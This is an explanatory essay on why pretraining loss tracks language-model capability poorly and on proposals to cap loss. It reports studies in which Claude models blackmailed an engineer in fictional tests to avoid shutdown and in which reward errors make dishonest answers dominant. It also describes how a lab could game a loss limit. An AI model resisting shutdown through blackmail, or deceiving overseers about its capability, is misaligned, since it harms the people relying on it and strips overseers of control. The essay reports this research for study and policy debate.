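The models that companies offer the public usually aren't pure predictors, because post-training, including reinforcement learning, changes how the base model behaves. Hubinger and colleagues thought that some models might still behave like predictors after this training, as if it were a very detailed prompt, but they were unsure whether this was true of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

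How far a model moves from its original predictions depends partly on whether engineers penalise it for changing. With a common form of penalty, the ideal result of reinforcement learning gives each answer a probability proportional to

p × e^(r/β),

where p is the base model's probability for the answer, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives a dishonest answer a probability of 1 per cent and an honest one 99 per cent, but the grader mistakenly gives the dishonest answer one point more. If β is 1, the probability of dishonesty rises to 2.7 per cent. If β is 0.1, it rises to 99.6 per cent. With a weak enough penalty, behaviour that was rare in human text can become the model's normal behaviour. The argument that a pure predictor has no reason to pursue goals no longer covers such a system, because training now does reward the effects of its answers.

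What a model learned in pretraining can still affect its behavior after safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas the tests let the model take actions with software tools. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do.

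Two results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though its safety training was partly tied to the name. And a base model trained on 14 million tokens of new stories about AI systems that behave well, then on ordinary conversations, misbehaved much less than one trained only on the conversations, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar tests.

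A larger experiment combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. These experiments show that text about AI can change how a model acts, which is consistent with the worry about predicting dangerous AI. They don't prove that science fiction caused the original behaviour, since good examples could help whatever the cause was.

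Kutasov and colleagues also found that training can improve a model's test results without improving its behaviour elsewhere. They trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the tests, and its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the assistant's ethical reasoning to the examples lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and using more of these examples lowered it to about 1 per cent. But training on situations so close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic had used this kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

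Training carried over better with a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice without having to act itself. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the tests, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour on the tests was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

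## 2023–2025: Capability rises while loss barely falls

Post-training can make a model more capable as well as better behaved. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models became far more capable while their pretraining loss barely fell, and many people concluded that scaling up pretraining had stopped working.

### Why people thought pretraining had run its course

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the period's most prominent attempt to improve a model by making it bigger. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, records their convention that each full version number stood for a hundredfold increase in scale, which suggests a tenfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. One of them summarized the approach as "Lower test loss means greater intelligence". The loss on OpenAI's own code fell from about 0.91 nats per token for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news'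 *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), to 0.876 for GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 still met a lukewarm reception. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it wouldn't crush benchmarks. Developers paid $75 per million tokens of input, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, OpenAI reported scores of 37 per cent for GPT-4.5, 9 per cent for GPT-4o and 87 per cent for o3-mini, a small model that had learned to reason at length before answering. People mostly noticed how far GPT-4.5 scored below o3-mini. In April OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

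Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that computing power kept growing but there was only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel that laboratories were using up. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform what models could do.

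The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report it published in March 2025. Seventy-six per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence.

These were predictions about the future, and they concerned different things. Sutskever's 2024 argument was about the supply of text, which could run short even if every extra token still lowered the loss. The AAAI question covered "current approaches" in general, so a respondent could have been doubting reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. None of these people had to explain why the part of progress that didn't come from lower loss was already rising fast.

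### How a model improves without a lower loss

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on post-training, and the reason isn't only that laboratories measure it first. The two kinds of training reward different things.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems uses tasks whose answers a program can verify, such as solving an equation with a known solution or writing a function that has to pass tests. Suppose the model writes 64 attempts at a problem and 13 are right. Training raises the probability of the tokens in those 13 attempts and lowers the probability of those in the other 51. The model becomes more likely to do whatever the successful attempts had in common, which might be splitting the problem into cases or checking a result before going on. This training doesn't reward the model for predicting what a person would write. People seldom write down their false starts, so reasoning that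 works well for a model may be quite improbable as human text.

Much of the benefit comes from using more tokens. Say a problem takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about 13 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If its first guesses get no better but it learns to reread its work and fix nine out of ten mistakes, each step is right 99.8 per cent of the time, and it solves the problem about 82 per cent of the time.

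Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggested in December 2026 that models differ in how effectively they use extra output. Using it better could raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss changes little. The researchers offered this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports.

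None of this lowers the loss, because a base model can't write notes before it predicts the next token of a document. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI acknowledges in a post on perplexity that reasoning in writing doesn't reduce perplexity.

When OpenAI introduced o3 in April 2025, it reported that reinforcement learning showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend it had seen in pretraining. This supports the claim that "scaling is all we need" if scaling means adding computing power to any kind of training, but not if it means scaling up the same training recipe.

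### GPT-4o and o3

The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, released 11 months apart. They have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores far higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index, from Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. A plain average wouldn't work, because models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. The index instead gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and looks for the values that best reproduce the observed scores with the formula

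expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.15, a model at 127 would score about 12 per cent and a model at 149 about 79 per cent. The scale has no natural zero, so a model at 150 isn't twice as capable as one at 75. Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Kaplan compared the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of this index. Faisal and 凤凰网 report the figures, and Epoch AI's own scores are close to Anthropic's.

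| Model | Released | Pretraining loss (nats per token) | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

The loss fell by 0.002 nats from GPT-4o to o3, while the score rose by 22 points, or 18 on Epoch AI's index. The best models without reasoning training had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the same improvement would have taken them three years or more. GPT-4.5 scored clearly lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5, though all three had the same loss, 0.279 in Anthropic's units.

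The table also shows that GPT-4.5 scored about 10 points more than GPT-4o, a result people tended to overlook in 2025. Neither model had the reasoning training that produced o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5 was the best model without it on Epoch AI's list. Some of the gain may come from better ordinary post-training, but it would be surprising if larger base models had stopped being better. GPT-4.5 looked disappointing largely because there was a cheaper way to gain even more. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI offered developers as a replacement at a small fraction of the price, had practically the same score.

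We can't credit reinforcement learning with the whole jump to o3. In its report on whether capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI points out that laboratories started using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning within the same few months. Their effects are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning taught the models to make good use of long answers.

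The timing does suggest that the package as a whole was responsible. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did only in late 2025. If each company sped up when it scaled up reasoning training, that would explain why the dates differ. This explanation is a guess from sparse data, and Anthropic doesn't publish how much reinforcement learning it used at each point.

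### Estimating the share that loss misses

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress in general happens without a lower loss, which can't be done by comparing only two models. The estimate used 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the base model's loss, corrected for its tokenizer, on text newer than any of the models' training data. Ivanov then used a linear formula to predict each reasoning model's score on the Epoch index from this loss and the reasoning model's release date.

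The formula fitted well (R² = 0.90). When two models had equally good base models, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. That is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models were gaining, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75. This share was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on web pages, computer code or a mixture of other texts, which matters because OpenAI measures only code, and newer models train on more code.

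So roughly half of the progress came without any improvement in the base model's loss. But the release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time, which includes not only reinforcement learning but also other methods, such as fine-tuning on answers written by stronger models. The sample is also small, at nineteen models, and restricting it to a single company's models could change the estimate considerably, though it stayed within the margin of error. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. Every model in the sample could already reason, so the estimate excludes the initial jump from GPT-4o to o1.

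### Better pretraining without more of it

Pretraining also improved during these years in ways that had little to do with size. Patel and Han took the best public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes started with GPT-2 and ended with the open model OLMo 2. Patel and Han then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, such as the 2019 recipe with 2025 text, to measure separately how much better data and better models helped.

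Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain, both measured at 10¹⁹ operations. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, a laboratory in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computing power it would have needed in 2019 to train an equally capable small model.

These numbers don't apply to GPT-4.5, because the largest training runs use something like ten million times more computing power than Patel and Han's experiments. A small network has so little capacity that engineers must choose its training text carefully, whereas a very large one can still learn what is useful from mediocre text. Heavy filtering could even hurt a large model, because the model would have to train on the remaining text dozens of times.

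The comparison probably understates the value of better designs, too. Patel and Han think these designs mattered mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ operations is too small to show this benefit. Patel and Han also left out artificial training text, which laboratories now use widely.

Still, the study offers one explanation for how pretraining could advance while OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat. A company can use an efficiency gain to make a better model or a cheaper one. GPT-4o had about the same loss as GPT-4, and OpenAI sold it at a small fraction of the price.

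### When a lower loss picks the worse model

Loss and ability can diverge even without reinforcement learning. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that of two plain predictors, the one with the lower loss may be right less often.

The reason is that loss measures confidence as well as correctness. Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. If it is right a fraction a of the time, its loss is

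−a ln c − (1 − a) ln (1 − c).

A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and 70 per cent confident has a loss of 0.61 nats. One that is right 80 per cent of the time but 99 per cent confident has a loss of 0.93, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6 nats. Anyone choosing by loss would pick the less accurate model. At 99 per cent confidence, the second model would have to be right about 87 per cent of the time to match the first model's loss.

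Veličković and colleagues also proved a result about copying long strings of zeros and ones. If a Transformer of the usual kind can copy some endless string with near-certainty, then there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with a loss close to zero. For example, a model copying a thousand digits, all zeros except for a final 1, might wrongly expect another zero and give the 1 a probability of 0.001. That is a loss of 6.9 nats on the final digit, but it adds only 0.007 to the average over the whole string. They saw the same tendency in Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 4 billion parameters.

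The proof about confidence assumes a model that assigns equal confidence to every answer, which real models don't. Pretraining also penalizes overconfidence, so a base model's probabilities tend to be reasonable on text like its training data. In the accompanying experiments, the wrong choice occurred mainly when the test data differed from the training data. The result is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-4o and o3, whose base models had nearly equal loss. It is a better reason to be cautious about small differences in loss, especially on text unlike the training data.

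### Not enough, or only postponed?

These years can be read as showing that predicting text was never going to be sufficient, because base models improved slowly and the big gains came from a method that rewards right answers. On this reading, the boldest form of Gao's scenario, which relies on the same training method and more computing power, failed its first serious test.

On the other reading, models had already learned the abilities in pretraining, and reinforcement learning drew them out. Raschka takes roughly this view, and describes pretraining in 2025 as boring rather than finished. Laboratories put off larger runs because they had better uses for the money.

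The costs make the second half of that plausible. Epoch AI gives illustrative figures of $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it. In late 2024, tripling the computing power for post-training became at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. With those figures, a laboratory could get a similar gain by spending another $4 million on post-training or another $400 million on pretraining. Reinforcement learning also requires a model to generate an enormous number of attempts. The chips of 2024 ran very large models slowly and expensively, so it made sense to start with smaller ones.

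OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining rather than postponed it. In a comment on the company's loss data in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) says it is basically common knowledge that OpenAI tried and failed to do so for two years. An engineering failure would still be little evidence of what a successful run could have achieved.

A fairly direct way to test whether reinforcement learning draws out abilities or creates them is to give the base model many attempts at the same problem. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time scores very poorly on a normal test, but it has a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If the base model can solve everything the trained model can, given enough attempts, training has only made rare successes common.

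In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared open models with and without reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the models with reinforcement learning did much better. With hundreds of attempts, the base models solved as many problems or more, which favours the view that pretraining had supplied the ability. A team at Nvidia then trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that its base model never solved in any number of attempts. Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities therefore seems to depend on how much of it a laboratory does, and the companies with the largest models were doing far more than either team.

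The amount of information involved also suggests that reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities more than it creates new ones. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so 100 million attempts give a model at most 12.5 megabytes of feedback, while pretraining shows it tens of terabytes of text. The model therefore probably learned most of its chemistry, for example, from pretraining. A small amount of feedback can still help a lot if it teaches a habit that applies everywhere, such as checking one's work. Reinforcement learning can also create ability when a task is narrow and practice is easy to generate. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess from wins and losses alone, without seeing any human games.

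One of the measures that Epoch AI examined, scores on the WeirdML test, did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hadn't concentrated on that kind of work. If the training had simply released a general ability to reason, WeirdML scores should probably have risen faster too, so some of the gains elsewhere may come from skills that models practised directly.

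A flat line on a chart of loss against release date could mean that pretraining had hit a limit and laboratories spent much more without lowering the loss, or that they spent about the same and trained cheaper models. Raschka asked for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish the two, but OpenAI hasn't published it. OpenAI did show that its base models began to improve quickly again in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that pretraining was exhausted.

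## 2026: Loss falls faster, and laboratories publish their curves

Laboratories rarely disclose the loss of their best models, because the figures help competitors judge where they stand. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but thought it was more urgent for all developers to share safety measures. Kaplan responded twelve days later by publishing Anthropic's curve.

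### What OpenAI published

OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that Pachocki doesn't name. Pachocki links these losses to abilities. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists fluent conversation beside GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and Aubard reports that Pachocki links the model at 0.76 to results in mathematics.

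The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token means that the typical probability a model gives the true token rose from 40 to 47 per cent (e^−0.91 and e^−0.76). Over a file of 1,000 tokens, the difference adds up to 150 nats, so the later model gives the whole file a probability about 10⁶⁵ times higher than GPT-4 did.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. This is an extrapolation, and he says he doesn't know what the abilities will be or whether anyone is testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well by then, partly because models will more often notice that they are being tested.

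The claim about compression fits 2026 better than the two years before it. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored about 20 points higher on capability indexes, and many people were surprised when models became able to work through long problems.

### The bend in the curve

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss would take four and a half years to fall by 0.1 nats at the earlier rate of 0.022 nats a year, but less than eight months at the later rate of 0.156. At the later rate, OpenAI would get from a loss of 0.76 to the window Pachocki describes in about five or six months.

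The steep line is fitted to only a few models spanning less than a year. Mowshowitz sees little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then an improvement starting with GPT-5.3 and a large drop by GPT-6.2. OpenAI's newest internal model has a still lower loss, but the three researchers left it out of their fit. The flat line's 13 points represent fewer than 13 separate attempts at pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, presumably because OpenAI built both on the same base model. Part of the flat stretch therefore reflects a decision to keep using an old base model rather than failed attempts to train a better one.

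The horizontal axis also shows dates instead of computing power. If the excess loss follows a power law and computing power grows at a steady rate, the excess shrinks by the same percentage each year. With an unchanged training recipe, the loss should then fall by less each year, so the curve would flatten instead of steepening.

If the loss has a floor of 0.30 nats and an exponent of 0.15, which is about the exponent Hoffmann and colleagues found for text, the slow rate corresponds roughly to computing power growing by 28 per cent a year, and the fast rate to sevenfold growth a year. These figures count better data and methods as extra computing power. The floor and exponent may both be wrong for code, but 28 per cent is so little for a laboratory at the frontier that the slow years need explaining as much as the fast months do.

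### Delayed research or help from AI

gw offers an explanation that covers both periods. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that it had no successful large run to use them in. Around March 2026 it finished a model with the code name Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guesses that GPT-6.2's base model followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more increase in scale. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

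The timing fits well, since Spud appeared almost exactly at the break. The explanation also requires only larger runs and ordinary improvements that arrived together.

Another possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a December interview in which Pachocki says these systems help turn an idea into something that works, with suggestions the human researcher hadn't thought of, but don't yet choose the main ideas or run a research programme. Pachocki thinks they could produce a series of large advances in pretraining within months.

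This is mostly a forecast. Help of the kind Pachocki describes probably contributed to the later models, but it can't account for much of a backlog that people had built up since 2024. The two explanations also predict different curves. If the backlog caused the steep decline in loss, the decline should slow again once OpenAI has used its stored improvements. It should stay as steep or become steeper if AI is doing more and more of the research. We should therefore learn more from the models of 2027 than from any further analysis of these 13 points.

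Anthropic's curve gives some independent evidence that a failure inside OpenAI doesn't fully explain the slow years. According to Faisal, the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's most capable internal system. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses and came out between June 2024 and February 2025, when OpenAI's loss was also flat. Both companies were then getting large gains from post-training, so they had less reason to replace their base models.

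Faisal also reports that Anthropic's methods have improved faster than its use of computing power has grown, and that outsiders had overestimated the computing power behind its 2026 models. OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures. Raschka expects some future gains to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. If OpenAI's improvement came mostly from work like that, the curve is evidence that pretraining can still improve models a lot, but not that the 2020 recipe would have been enough.

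### Could the measurement be at fault?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small.

A small set makes each loss less certain, but it affects the differences between models less, because every model predicts the same files. Suppose the set has 100 files, and the improvement from one model to another varies between files with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The average improvement then has a standard error of 0.05/√100 = 0.005 nats. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is 30 times that, so chance is unlikely to have produced the bend, although a small set could still be unrepresentative of code in general.

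OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, nearly two years before the break. If OpenAI didn't correct for it, the change would mainly have hidden earlier progress, making the slow years look slower than they were and exaggerating the ratio between the two slopes. For example, if the new tokenizer splits the same code into 3 per cent fewer tokens, a real fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.88 would appear as a fall to 0.907, or almost no change. A second uncorrected change could have created the bend, but nobody has reported one large enough. The new tokenizer would have to produce 16 per cent more tokens to lower the loss from 0.88 to 0.76 without any better prediction.

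Ord's objection to the use of code is harder to dismiss, because a model trained on more code can get better at predicting code without getting better at predicting essays or scientific papers. In the open-weight models that Ivanov compared, losses on code and on other texts were strongly correlated. This supports using loss on code as a general measure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's loss on ordinary text also fell seven times faster, which OpenAI could easily check.

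Code is also an unusual sample of the process Gao had in mind. A codebase reveals a lot about how programmers reason but very little about how people quarrel, grieve or remember a holiday. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the held-out files, part of the process behind those files wasn't human, and later models might predict them more accurately simply because the later models resemble the earlier ones.

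### How much excess loss is left

To apply Gao's scenario to these figures, we would need to know the floor for OpenAI's code, and Pachocki says that nobody does. OpenAI had estimated something like it before. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how researchers predicted GPT-4's loss on internal code shortly after training began, with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is computing power, b is negative and c is the loss that remains with unlimited computing power. They fitted it to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the prediction was very accurate.

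They didn't publish c, and an accurate prediction of the next model's loss wouldn't make it reliable. Many combinations of a, b and c can give similar losses for the next model but different limits, as the two fits to DeepMind's data did. The constant also describes only one recipe, so a better network design or better training text could bring the loss below it, though the expected loss can't fall below the entropy of the code itself.

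The same fall in loss can therefore mean very different things. Both floors below are hypothetical, and the row on computing power again assumes an exponent of 0.15.

| | Floor at 0.30 | Floor at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss at 0.91 (GPT-4) | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Excess loss at 0.76 (recent model) | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Share of the excess removed | 25% | 48% |
| Increase in computing power with the same effect | 7 times | 80 times |
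| Excess loss at 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Time from 0.76 to the floor at the recent rate | 3 years | 1 year |

The last row shows how soon the straight-line trend must end. It can't be a forecast, because the loss would start falling more slowly before it got there. If the floor is 0.60, OpenAI has removed about half of GPT-4's excess loss and should see the curve flatten within a year. If the floor is 0.30, it has removed a quarter, and the steep decline could last longer.

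The recent pace slightly favours the lower floor. If the floor were 0.60, a fall of 0.156 nats a year would require better methods and larger runs together to equal more than a hundredfold increase in computing power each year. That is hard to believe, but the figure depends on the exponent, which OpenAI hasn't published for code. The only firm limit is that the floor must be below the lowest loss any model has reached, allowing for sampling error.

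### A different surprise from the one Gao expected

In OpenAI's data, the loss departed from its usual trend, whereas Gao had feared that models would suddenly learn to reason while the loss stayed on trend. According to Techkoll, two capability indexes, the ECI and the MCI, show no matching break, a mismatch that METR's hypothesis about extra output is meant to explain.

The indexes may also miss some improvements because they combine benchmark scores. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete while loss has remained informative. Once models get nearly every question right, a test can't measure a large improvement. The mathematics that Pachocki ties to a loss of 0.76 is at least a sign that ability changed in ways older tests wouldn't capture.

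The size of the fall doesn't fit Gao's account well either. If the whole fall came from tokens that need reasoning, and the probability the models gave those tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.9, they would have to make up about 7 per cent of all tokens (0.15/2.20). Gao expected them to be far rarer. It's more likely that the newer models predict many kinds of token a little better, and that better reasoning accounts for part of the gain.

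Gao was right that a loss curve gives little idea of what models will be able to do. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded to OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. In a discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, a LessWrong commenter had made the same complaint about the Penn Treebank, an older test of language models. A loss of 0.80 bits per character on that test doesn't explain why a model there is useful when a model at 0.90 is mostly useless. Pachocki's forecast of a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify any abilities either.

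The bend gave some warning, but only to people who could see the curve. Everyone else learned of it about nine months after the break.

### A proposal to limit loss

Pachocki wanted to use the figures to slow development. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not train past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition. Aubard notes that the post announces no agreement and that the industry has adopted no threshold.

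A cap on loss would limit a model's abilities whether improvements came from larger machines, human researchers or AI. A cap on computing power wouldn't stop a laboratory from using better methods to train a stronger model with the same number of operations. Kaplan agrees that loss is a far better measure of a model's abilities than total training computation.

Companies would first need a common scale for comparing loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models seem closer to any fixed limit. People at OpenAI replied that this was easy to adjust for. Measuring bits per byte on one shared set of texts would correct for the difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble the set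 fairly easily.

The unknown floor is a bigger problem for anyone choosing the limit. A limit of 0.65 would have no effect if the floor were 0.70. If the floor were 0.60, lowering the loss from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the excess above it, but if the floor were 0.30, it would remove only an eighth. The same reduction in loss may therefore bring very different gains in ability.

### Kaplan's objections

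Kaplan supports sharing loss data but gives three reasons not to rely on limits based on loss. One is that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan says it indicates a minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be very capable, yet its loss would be infinite because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero. A less obvious trick would be to train a model to give a probability of about 10⁻³⁵ to a symbol that makes up a thousandth of all tokens. Each occurrence would have a loss of 80 nats, which would raise the average by 0.08, enough to make a model at 0.68 look like one at 0.76. Its other predictions could stay as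 good as before. Auditors who saw the losses of individual tokens would catch this at once, but subtler versions might pass as ordinary choices about data or training objectives. Kaplan says people could manipulate capability indexes too, though at greater cost.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller base models. This may be more dangerous because reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, rewards a model for the effects of its answers. Mowshowitz shares this worry and says more reinforcement learning reliably makes alignment worse, even when a model's scores on alignment tests improve.

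Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, because an estimated half or so of the gains in open-weight models came without a lower loss. This assumes that the result carries over to the leading closed models. The slowdown may be smaller still, because laboratories under a limit would move people and computing power from pretraining to post-training.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures. Laboratories would track a model's capability after post-training, test directly whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the laboratories to check the results. The first measure covers what loss doesn't measure, and the third addresses the situation Kaplan most wants to avoid, where AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.

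### Qualified support from the AI Futures Project

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered a simple version of the proposal in which companies don't train any model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They think it would help, but less than some other ways to slow development.

Their main reservation is that researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause. If companies stopped at a loss of 0.76 for a year but learned enough to lower it by another 0.156, the first new model after the pause could go almost straight to 0.60, past the whole window that Pachocki expects to bring new abilities. A company that broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the methods, could make the same jump. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. Zach Stein-Perlman raised the same problem in a comment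 on Davidmanheim's post and would rather limit computing power or require a delay before companies deploy new models.

They also find it plausible that more post-training could turn an existing base model into an AI researcher better than any human. That model could then help build stronger systems despite the cap. If so, the remaining excess loss matters much less than Gao's scenario implies, because the dangerous step wouldn't require a better predictor.

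They still support the proposal. Accumulating unused methods does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and companies could lift the limit gradually. People would probably notice obvious manipulation, and developers could then amend the standard. They aren't very worried about the unknown floor, because they think there is already enough reason to slow down, whatever the loss at which the next abilities appear.

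Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concern about AI systems improving themselves. Anthropic did not set a limit on loss.
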